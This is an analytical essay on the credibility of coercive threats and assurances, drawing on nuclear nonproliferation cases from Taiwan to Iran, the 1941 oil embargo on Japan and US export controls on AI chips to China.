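Taiwan depended on an American defence treaty and on American fuel for its power reactors. In 1976, after signs that its scientists were working on reprocessing, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised Washington that they would stop. American officials wanted more than a promise, so in 1977 they threatened to end nuclear cooperation. Taiwan then gave up its reprocessing work and shut down its research reactor for a time. Ending cooperation would have been fairly easy for the United States, which was already moving closer to Taiwan's enemy, China.

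Taiwan later resumed some of the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States. The Reagan administration then made Taiwan close the reactor permanently. The defence treaty had ended eight years earlier, but Taiwan still relied on American weapons and nuclear fuel.

West Germany had stronger protection than either. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops there, along with nuclear weapons to which West German soldiers had physical access. West German leaders still wanted their own nuclear weapons, because nobody could guarantee that the Americans would stay. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, examined their efforts from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that protection alone did not stop them. The United States also had to threaten to withdraw its protection and promise to maintain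 it if West Germany complied.

That threat was believable because American governments wanted to leave. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how, in the first decade of the Cold War, they tried to build up France and West Germany so that American troops could go home. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

Miller (2016), reviewing Gerzhoy's work in *Article Review 50*, found the account convincing but was unsure how much reassurance an ally needs. West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Johnson dropped plans for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, even though the troops and the treaty were still in place.

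### Threatening to leave a frightened ally

More than half of the thirty or so states that have considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, doubts that threatening to abandon such allies works well, since they may want a bomb because they fear abandonment.

A small calculation suggests when a threat to withdraw protection can stop an ally from building a bomb. Suppose American protection is worth 10 to the ally and a bomb is worth 6. Let *r* be the chance that the protector will stay if the ally complies, and let *t* be the chance that a protector that would otherwise have stayed will leave if the ally builds. Complying is then worth 10*r* and building is worth 6 + 10*r*(1 − *t*), so the ally complies only if *r* × *t* is at least 0.6.

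| How the protector looks to the ally | *r* | *t* | *r* × *t* | Ally's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly committed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Builds |
| Has brought some troops home | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.675 | Complies |
| About to leave anyway | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Builds |

A protector's threat to leave an ally that builds a bomb works only when the protector's commitment is neither too firm nor too weak. The ally won't believe the threat if the protector is firmly committed, and it has little to lose by ignoring the threat if the protector is about to leave anyway. In practice, the threat works over an even narrower range of commitment, because a bomb is worth more to a state that has lost its protector.

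Lanoszka thinks the best way to pressure an ally is through its economic and technological dependence. Losing a loan makes an ally poorer but no less safe, so it gives the ally no new reason to want a bomb. The warning of November 1975 fits this view, though Lanoszka also considers South Korea an easy target because its programme was at an early stage.

He also points out that pressure did not end South Korean interest in nuclear weapons. In 1977, when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States offer his country the same nuclear protection as Japan. This astonished the American ambassador, because South Korea already had that protection, with American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korean breaches of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.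 American pressure clearly closed facilities in South Korea and Taiwan, but there is less evidence that it changed what their governments wanted.

### Targets that can hit back

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1994 it began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb the site. Administration officials thought a strike would destroy the reactor, but North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months.

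In the basic game, the established actor loses 8 if it accepts a build-up. Suppose it loses 3 if it strikes, and another 100 if the rival retaliates. A 5% chance of retaliation then raises the expected loss from striking to 8, and any higher chance makes accepting the build-up the better choice. Even a small risk of North Korean retaliation was enough to weaken the American threat.

Former president Carter visited Pyongyang in June, and the crisis ended in October when North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The risk of war may have helped persuade North Korea to negotiate. But it stopped in exchange for new benefits, whereas South Korea had stopped mainly to avoid losing what it already had.

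### Targets whose help is needed

Pakistan's leverage over the United States came from its border with Afghanistan rather than from guns aimed at an American ally's capital. In April 1979 the United States cut off most of its aid because Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant. That December Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the United States needed to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance. Jimmy Carter offered $400 million in aid, which President Zia-ul-Haq dismissed as "peanuts". Ronald Reagan's administration then agreed to provide $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress set aside the law that barred the aid.

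In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which barred aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that it had no nuclear explosive device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this each year through 1989, despite growing evidence of Pakistan's progress. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and most aid stopped. By then Pakistan had probably made everything it needed for a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

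The law on aid to Pakistan was the same in 1989 and 1990, but by 1990 Washington had much less to lose by cutting off the aid. The law left the judgment to the president, who had strong reason to be generous as long as the war lasted. The threat against South Korea was more believable because the administration could not grant the credits without Congress.

### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

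If threats work best on dependent states, looking only at the states that suffered sanctions makes threats seem less effective than they are. Suppose ten governments want a nuclear bomb. For six of them, the harm from sanctions would outweigh the value of the bomb, and for the other four it would not. If all ten believe the threat, the six never start, while the four start, suffer sanctions and carry on. A historian who looked only at the sanctions would find four failures, although the threat had stopped six of the ten governments.

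Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat into law and the United States began to carry it out regularly. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple in the decades after. Miller found that states that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain.

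His argument also explains why South Korea and Taiwan began programmes they later gave up. A state that foresees sanctions and builds anyway has already decided it can bear them, but one that did not expect them may give in once it realises its mistake. Miller similarly suggests that West Germany may not have expected so much pressure because Washington had no reputation for applying it.

In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, on Miller's later book about American policy, Julia MacDonald calls his case for sanctions convincing. Lanoszka objects that the United States put pressure on South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have learned much from it. But the laws were public, and so was the end of aid to Pakistan. A harder problem is that, in the same years, more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suppliers tightened their rules, so it is difficult to say how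 much of the decline was due to sanctions.

### Why strong states often fail

One might expect the strongest states to make the most successful threats. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which a state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target fully complied in 87 of them, or 41.4%. (Few of the threats had an explicit deadline, although Schelling had thought compellence needed one.)

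| | Success if true | Success if false |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener spends more on its armed forces than the target | 36.2% | 59.6% |
| Only the threatener has nuclear weapons | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Threatener is a democracy | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Threatener mobilises troops or holds conspicuous manoeuvres | 50.0% | 12.5% |

Sechser explained the poor record of strong states in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). A target that gives in may look easy to push around, so it has to consider what the threatener or others will demand next. Suppose the target loses 5 by meeting one demand and would lose another 5 by meeting a second.

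- A weak state threatens a war that would cost the target 7. The target sees a 30% chance of a second demand, so giving in costs it 6.5 on average, and it gives in.
- A strong state threatens a war that would cost the target 9. The target sees a 90% chance of a second demand, so giving in costs it 9.5, and it refuses.

The strong state could solve the problem by reducing its demand or offering compensation worth more than 0.5. But if it wrongly believes that the target sees only a 50% chance of a second demand, it will expect the target to lose 7.5 by giving in and see no need to offer anything. Sechser argues that military strength makes this kind of mistake more likely.

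His example is Finland. In October 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered a larger area further north in exchange. Finland refused, although it was far weaker, and the Soviet Union invaded at the end of November. Finland's fears were reasonable, given that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn and lost their independence the following summer.

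The same fear should be stronger when the demand is to stop a build-up, because a target that gives up its weapons loses a means of refusing the next demand. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) stress in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs a believable assurance as well as a believable threat.

Sechser's figures have other possible explanations. Weak states probably threaten stronger ones only when they care a great deal, whereas a strong state can make a threat over something minor and then drop it. *Strategies of Coercion are Effective* (Borghard 2021), an essay that disputes the claim in its title, attributes many American failures to overlooking how much more the target cared. The figures also do not control for other differences, and more than half of the demands concerned territory.

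The nuclear result is especially uncertain because it rests on 33 cases, six of them successes. *Standoffs*, a later analysis of more than 200 threats, finds that nuclear-armed states are no more successful than others. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time, and they expect a large nuclear advantage to help in some crises. None of this work suggests that a nuclear arsenal makes it easy to make a rival stop its build-up.

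### Governments and leaders

Fearon expected democratic leaders to make more believable threats than other leaders, but in Sechser's data their threats did very slightly worse. Shows of force did much better, which led Sechser to question whether public pledges work better than spending money on mobilisation. But governments may mobilise mainly when they already intend to fight, so the show of force may not be what persuaded the target.

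A democracy can divide control over a penalty, as the American loan to South Korea showed, but it can also reverse its policy at the next election. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF notes that President Trump's rejection of the nuclear agreement with Iran showed how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by the opposing political party. A rival may therefore wait for a more lenient government, or refuse a deal that the next government might break.

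In a dictatorship, the threatener has to persuade one person. Habib and Lord reported that Park had personally taken part in the decision to refuse, and that American officials disagreed about how to approach him. Some wanted to speak to the prime minister instead, so that Park could change his mind without losing face. Others replied that this had failed twice, and that avoiding Park would make Washington look unconcerned. As a fallback, Habib and Lord suggested delaying construction of the plant by five years, which would have let Park retreat with dignity.

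A change of leader can also help. Chiang Ching-kuo died in January 1988, within days of Chang's flight, and his successor had to deal with the American demands while he was still establishing himself. A new leader can blame a predecessor for the programme and need not defend a decision of his own. (He may also want to prove that he is no weaker than the last one.)

### Waiting for somebody else to act

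So far only one established actor has had to decide whether to carry out a threat. Suppose instead that there are two, and that each would lose 8 if the build-up went ahead and 5 if it attacked. One attack would be enough to stop the build-up. An established actor on its own would certainly attack, but when there are two, each would prefer the other to do it.

If the two worried states decide separately and neither has a special responsibility to act, each holds back with probability 5/8, where the expected loss from waiting (8 × 5/8) equals the 5 lost by attacking. The chance that both hold back is 25/64, so an attack follows about 61% of the time. This is just below the 62.5% needed to deter the rising actor in the basic game, so the threat, which always worked with one worried state, fails with two. With five, the chance of an attack falls to 44%.

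This problem disappears if everyone knows who will act. After President Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007, Israel knew that nobody else would do it.

A single state can destroy a reactor, but withholding supplies requires every important seller to take part, because any one of them can undo the embargo. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* argues that the United States could not build a system against the spread of nuclear weapons without persuading its allies to give up profitable sales. France would have earned money from the South Korean plant, while South Korea's neighbours and the United States would have borne most of the danger.

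### States and companies

A company can't stop a competitor by attacking its factory, and competition law restricts price wars meant to drive the competitor out. But companies have some options that states mostly lack. They can sign contracts that a court will enforce, and an established company can buy a newcomer, whose owners may be glad to sell.

A state that threatens a company is in a strong position, because enforcing the law is routine and the company cannot retaliate with force. But the state cannot collect more than the company is worth, since the owners lose only what they have invested. Deterring the project with a gain of 100 took an expected punishment of 98, which a company worth 50 could not pay. The state would instead have to prosecute the managers personally or stop the project. It may hesitate to do either if it needs what the company makes, as Washington hesitated over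 Pakistan.

| Feature of the actors | Effect on the credibility of the threat | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Target depends on the threatener for credit, fuel or weapons | Raises it | Withholding help usually costs less than attacking; South Korea, Taiwan |
| Target depends on the threatener for protection | Raises it only if leaving looks possible but not inevitable | West Germany |
| Target can retaliate heavily | Lowers it | North Korea |
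| Threatener needs the target's help | Lowers it | Pakistan until 1990 |
| Threatener is much stronger | Raises it, but makes a promise to stop there less believable | Finland |
| Only the threatener has nuclear weapons | No clear increase | Few successes in Sechser's data |
| Threatener is a democracy | No clear effect | 40.0% success against 42.1% |
| Legislature shares control of the penalty | Raises it, unless the law lets the executive avoid acting | South Korea compared with Pakistan |
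| Threatener may soon change its government | Lowers it | The target can wait |
| Several established actors could each act alone | Lowers it, unless everyone knows who will act | Syria's reactor |
| Penalty requires several sellers to cooperate | Lowers it | South Korea's French plant |
| Threatener and target are companies | Lowers it for force, raises it for contracts | Courts forbid the one and enforce the other |
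| A state threatens a company | Raises it, unless the state needs the company | Law enforcement is routine |

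## Promising safety to those who stop

The basic game assumed that nobody attacks a rising actor that holds back. If the rising actor expects an attack anyway, the threat to attack if it builds is as credible as before, but holding back no longer avoids the harm. Holding back brings −6, the same as building and being attacked. The rising actor will therefore build even if it is 99% sure that building will lead to an attack, because a 1% chance of finishing the build-up is better than none.

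A smaller doubt has a smaller effect. If the rising actor sees an even chance of being attacked after holding back, holding back is worth −3. It will then build unless it thinks the chance that building would trigger an attack is at least 81%, up from 62.5% when it felt safe holding back. A threat therefore needs an *assurance*, a believable promise that an actor that complies will not suffer the threatened harm anyway.

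### Why strength makes the promise harder to believe

Suppose the established actor buys long-range bombers. The rising actor now thinks the chance of being attacked if it builds up has risen from 70% to 80%, but it also starts to see a 50% chance of being attacked if it holds back. It would have held back before the purchase, but now it builds, because an 80% chance of attack is now just short of what is needed to deter it.

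Cebul and colleagues argue that a state that expects to win a war is more willing to fight if a target defies it, and for the same reason more willing to make further demands if the target gives in. They think a strong state can still reassure targets if it earns a reputation for restraint by leaving those that comply alone. Their example is the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and bound Germany by a series of treaties. France and Russia did not ally against Germany for decades.

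An experiment in March 2018 tested the argument on 1,028 Americans, who advised on an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied which side was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam. On scales from 0 to 4, a stronger China made the threat more believable by 0.45 points and the assurance less believable by 0.21. When China had kept its agreement, its assurance was more believable by 0.35 points, the believability of its threat did not clearly change, and participants were about 13% less willing to resist it.

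Strength still helped China on balance. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical participant saw only an even chance that China would carry out its threat, so extra strength could make the threat much more believable. More strength might do a state more harm than good if everybody already believes its threats, but the experiment did not test that. The participants were also ordinary citizens answering questions about islands, not officials deciding whether to give up a weapons programme.

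### Why a target that complies may suffer anyway

Punishing a target that has given in hurts the punisher too and seems pointless. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) explains why governments may do it anyway. Some are insincere, like Japan, which kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. Others want to impress onlookers, as Henry Kissinger did in 1975 when he pressed for air strikes on Cambodia even after it released the crew of the *Mayaguez*.

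Sincere governments can also fail to spare a target that meets a demand, often because they have tied one penalty to several demands. Suppose a state values its nuclear programme and its missiles at 3 each, and sanctions that set it back by 5 will end only if it gives up both. It keeps both, since giving up one brings no relief and giving up both would set it back by 6. If the threatener ties 3.5 of the sanctions to the nuclear programme and 1.5 to the missiles, the state gives up the nuclear programme, although the total penalty is the same. South Africa's white government faced an undivided penalty in the 1980s, when it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about its bomb.

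A new dispute can have the same effect. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money in return for five detainees. Iran freed them. But before it could use any of the money, the Iranian-backed group Hamas attacked Israel, and Washington had the money frozen again.

Allies or a legislature may also insist on punishment even after the government that made the threat is satisfied. And a concession can reveal something that makes that government angrier, as Iraqi officials feared each new admission would in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", which, if true, gave him no reason to admit the inspectors.

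Pauly's remedies follow from these causes. A threatener can give each demand its own penalty, keep potential spoilers out of the bargaining, and show the target how much it already knows, so that a confession reveals little. He admits that fear sometimes works without these steps. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, even though nobody had tried to reassure it. But it moved the effort into activities that were easier to deny. In the model in Kydd and McManus's *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2015), threats are widely useful because they secure a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them.

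### Libya, 2003 and 2011

In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear programme, which was still at an early stage. The United States had invaded Iraq that March, and a common explanation is that he feared being next. The Atlantic Council puts more weight on sanctions and isolation, which led him to use the programme as a bargaining chip. In Pauly's account, the invasion and Saddam's capture made Qaddafi ask for more reassurance, because he suspected that the Americans and British meant to disarm him and attack anyway. To reassure him, they kept opponents of a deal out of the talks. They also showed him what they had learned by penetrating the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, so he knew a confession would tell them little new.

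In 2008 Qaddafi was still pleased enough with the bargain to advise Iran to give up its nuclear programme. When he used force against an uprising in 2011, American, British and other aircraft bombed his troops, and rebels killed him that October. Pauly says the United States and Britain broke the bargain, while Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States arguably did. A ruler deciding whether to disarm cares more about whether he will survive than about the reason for an attack, even if one could argue that the 2003 promise did not cover an intervention in response to an uprising.

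Other governments were quick to draw a lesson publicly from Libya. The Japan Times (2016) quotes a North Korean spokesman who said in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been "an invasion tactic". That year Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for loading his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West, according to Manara Magazine (2026), which argues that Tehran misread the case. Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father that December, has also spoken of a lesson from the Middle East.

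These statements are weak evidence that Libya changed what either government did. North Korea had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built them, though it may help explain why it kept them. The Japan Times article describes the lesson as confirming a long-held belief. The Wilson Center's *North Korea's Lesson from Gaddafi* calls politics under Kim a black box. Any government that wants a bomb would find the Libyan example useful to cite, whether or not it had learned from it. Khamenei accepted limits on Iran's nuclear programme four years after his sermon about Qaddafi.

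### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In its agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection by the IAEA in return for relief from sanctions. Pauly finds that the agreement used most of his remedies. American negotiators kept Iran's missiles and foreign policy out of the talks, separated the nuclear sanctions from the others, and secured a law limiting Congress's ability to interfere with the relief. He also notes that Iran began negotiating only after the threat of an Israeli attack had become less credible, which is hard to explain if fear alone produced the deal.

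The agreement protected the other powers better than it protected Iran. If any party complained to the UN Security Council that Iran was not complying, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States faced no such penalty for leaving. Iran's main protection was that it kept its engineers and many of its centrifuges, so it could restart its program, whereas Libya had shipped its equipment away.

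In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. A target can foresee that a later president may abandon a deal. Suppose it gains 5 from a deal that lasts eight years and loses 5 from one that breaks down. If each of two elections has a 30% chance of bringing in a president who will leave, the deal has only a 49% chance of lasting, and the target should refuse it even if the president who signs it is sincere.

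Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The timing is good evidence that the American withdrawal mattered, but does not show that Iran had learned distrust. A government that had never trusted Washington would also have stopped complying once it no longer benefited from doing so. In June 2023, according to the United States Institute of Peace, Khamenei was still open to a nuclear agreement, but warned officials that "misplaced trust" had hurt Iran. Two years later, the Iranian state news agency IRNA (2025) reported that he cited Iran's struggle to buy 20% enriched fuel as his lesson in American unreliability. That dispute preceded the agreement, so his distrust, or at least his case for it, did not begin in 2018. The attack of February 2026, two days after a round of talks, will have made any future American assurance harder to believe.

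### When the rising actor has to promise

A rising actor may also need to reassure rivals that are considering a preventive attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to the United States and advanced AI. Some people expect the first country with AI that outperforms humans at most mental work to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that such a lead is certain, or even likely, to be possible. But rivals that expect one may attack before the United States develops such AI. The United States could try to prevent an attack by showing that it would not use the AI to threaten another country's survival.

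They identify two obstacles. The *power-shift problem* is that the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger. A sum of money that would restrain it today might be trivial after years of AI-driven growth, and countries that could punish it today for breaking its word might no longer be able to. The *type-shift problem* is that the United States' intentions may change. A new president may want different things, and even the same president may be tempted to dominate other countries once doing so becomes easy.

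Their appendices model this as a game, which is easier to follow with numbers. The United States is either restrained, and gains nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive, and gains 10. Only the United States knows which type it is. It first chooses a signal that lowers its own payoff by *m*. The rival then decides whether to attack, in which case each side loses 5. If there is no attack, the United States obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival, which would then lose 100.

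| Signal | When the United States pays *m* | Can it hold back an aggressive United States? | Can it reveal which kind it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it dominates | Yes, if *m* is at least 10 | Only in a special case |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens | No | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does with its advantage | No | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | At once, but it gets the money back if it holds back | Yes, if *m* is at least 10 | Only in a special case |

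Sunk costs fail because an aggressive United States has more to gain from avoiding an early war. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to 5 to prevent the attack, while an aggressive one would accept up to 15, because it would avoid the same loss of 5 and later gain 10. The aggressive one will therefore copy any display that a restrained one is willing to make. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

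Both kinds of government make a pledge or deposit of at least 10, so the rival doesn't learn which kind it faces. It no longer needs to know, because neither kind would gain by dominating it. The special case in the table arises if an aggressive government is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up, that it would rather fight now. With these numbers, it would have to lose at least 5 by holding back, and the pledge or deposit would have to be at least 15. It would then refuse to make the pledge, which would show the rival that it is aggressive.

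In the last appendix, a restrained government can turn aggressive after it has sent its signal. The rival then holds off only if the chance of this change is no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination, here 5 in 100. This limit applies only when the pledge is too small to bind the later government. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 10, a government that has come to value domination at 10 will still keep the pledge, but one that has come to value it at 30 will not.

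### Pledges, deposits and locks

In practice, a penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. They suggest several smaller steps that might add up, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. Some steps could backfire, since new rules for AI-designed weapons, for example, might convince rivals that such weapons are on the way.

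The United States could make a larger deposit by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This avoids having to set a date for returning the deposit, after which the promise would lapse. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a country with overwhelming power might take it back. A related mechanism would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike, much as UN sanctions on Iran were to return automatically, but a false alarm could then be disastrous.

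The strongest assurance, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, would make domination impossible. The United States might build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, or that refuses to use them no matter who gives the order, though developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to be sure that no secret system existed elsewhere, that ordinary research by the permitted systems would not produce the same weapons, and that those systems would not help build a successor without these limits.

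Weapons could carry similar locks. An *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have an incentive to fake an attack so that it could fire, and an enemy would have an incentive to hide a real attack from it. A lock that switches off a missile over a rival's territory is simpler, since it depends only on the missile's location. Either kind of lock would reassure rivals only if it covered most of the arsenal and they could check that nobody had removed it.

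Patell and Guest accept that the most powerful of these devices are speculative and far outside what American governments would now consider. If a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, they think reassurance may require both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The combined chance of domination is 6%. If domination would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss is 6, so the rival prefers a war in which it expects to lose 5. Lowering only the last probability to 30% reduces the expected loss to 4.5, and the rival waits. Modest steps could be enough to prevent a war, but only if the rival already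 sees war and waiting as almost equally bad.

### Testing a friendly rival

An established actor can also make a rising actor's behaviour easier to interpret. A hostile rising state has a reason to act friendly until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so its cooperation reveals little about its intentions. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, finds that limited containment (measures short of war that hold the rising state back) can make cooperation more revealing by reducing the benefit of pretending.

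Suppose, for instance, that a hostile state would lose 2 now by acting friendly but gain 5 later if its rival relaxes and lets it grow. It will pretend to be friendly. If the rival keeps up enough containment to reduce the later gain to 1, pretending is no longer worthwhile and the hostile state reveals its hostility. A friendly state still cooperates, because it wants to anyway. In Yoder's model, cooperation under containment is informative enough to dissuade the established actor from a preventive war, even when a large power shift is coming. The drawback is that states with compatible goals spend some time competing.

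Containment has to remove most of what a hostile state would gain by pretending to be friendly, which is difficult when that gain is very large. Suppose a decisive advantage were worth 100 to the state and acting friendly meant giving up 2. If containment removed four fifths of the advantage's value, 20 would remain, ten times what the state gave up.

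## Withholding what a build-up needs

A state can hold back a rising rival without fighting by refusing to sell it something it needs. Like bombing a reactor, this is a form of denial, but it works by withholding inputs, such as oil for a navy or the processors used to train AI models. The seller usually loses only some income, so the threat is easier to believe than a threat of war.

### How long a buyer can hold out

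An embargo achieves little if another seller can supply the same goods. Suppose one country controls the whole supply of an input the build-up needs. The buyer has enough in stock for two years and would need six years to start producing its own. If sales stop today, the build-up continues for two years and then halts for four.

Advance warning of an embargo can let the buyer avoid any halt in its build-up, although most threats need advance warning to work. If the buyer learns of the embargo three years ahead, it can start developing its own production at once and add a year's worth of supplies to its stocks. When sales stop, it needs three more years to finish developing production and has enough supplies to last until then.

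A buyer may prepare for an embargo even if nobody has threatened one. Suppose producing at home would cost it 3 more than importing, and an embargo that caught it unprepared would cost it 20. Preparing is worthwhile if the buyer thinks the chance of an embargo is above 15%. A seller that wants to keep its customer dependent therefore has to credibly promise to keep selling, which is hard if it has cut off sales before.

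The buyer may also attack while it still has stocks. Suppose that giving in to the seller's demands is worth −6 to the buyer, and that a war to seize supplies elsewhere is worth 5 if it wins and −12 if it loses. Today it has a 40% chance of winning, so war is worth −5.2 on average. In a year, with half its fuel gone, the chance will be 20% and war will be worth −8.6. The buyer therefore prefers to fight now, even though it would give in if it waited a year. A seller can be right that shortages would eventually force the buyer to yield and still end up in a war before they do.

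### Japan, 1941

By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought most of its oil from the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt had already stopped sales of aviation fuel and some scrap iron and steel. According to Defense Media Network, he did not ban all oil sales because he hoped the threat of a total ban would make Japan change course.

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, within reach of the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets on 25 July. Each shipment to Japan then needed licences for both export and payment (The Globalist, *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, 2013). JACAR, a Japanese official archive, describes a ban on all oil exports. But *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a post on the history blog Friar Musings, argues that Washington did not formally declare a ban that month,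 and that Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, turned an ambiguous freeze into an embargo by the way he carried it out.

Either way, the oil stopped. Japan had reserves for 18 to 24 months, or less if it widened the war. On 6 September its leaders resolved to be ready for war by late October if talks failed. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, argued that Japan would only grow weaker by waiting. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, but the United States also wanted it out of China. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering while Japanese forces seized the oil fields to the south.

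Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the embargo. Pash, in *The China Card*, contrasts Charles Beard, who accused Roosevelt of secretly manoeuvring Japan into war, with Herbert Feis, who stressed rigid American diplomacy and bureaucratic infighting. Pash adds that many Americans wanted an explanation that emphasized their country's virtues instead of its shortcomings. Nakagawa accepts that countless causes were intertwined but looks for the few that finally broke economic relations between the two countries.

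The embargo explains the timing of the war better than it explains the quarrel between Japan and the United States. Japan had invaded China and moved into Indochina while it could still buy American oil, and it could have regained access to that oil by giving up those conquests. But the embargo left Japan a limited time before it could no longer hope to fight. Continued sales would have done harm too, by fuelling the conquests that Roosevelt was trying to stop.

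### American controls on AI chips

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that AI developers use to train their models. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few friendly governments can therefore control the supply.

The United States began to use this position against China on 7 October 2022. The first rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections between them, which kept them under the limits. A year later the Bureau replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density (computing power relative to the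 chip's size), according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to pass the new test.

The dates below are when the Bureau released or published its rules, except for the H20 decisions, which the government made without publishing a rule.

| Date | American decision | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
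| 25 October 2023 | New performance tests; more countries covered | Tighter |
| 5 December 2024 | Further controls on chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| 16 January 2025 | Stricter checks by companies that make and package chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | H20 sales to China require a licence | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, with 15% of the revenue going to the government | Looser |
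| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| 19 November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the H200 could be sold to China in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences with a review of each application. Exporters may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as they ship to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. By the government's measure of processing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, whose sale Washington had stopped nine months earlier.

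### Smuggling, renting and building at home

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can try to smuggle it or rent time on one in another country. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The forecast predates the rule of November 2026.

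That rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers.

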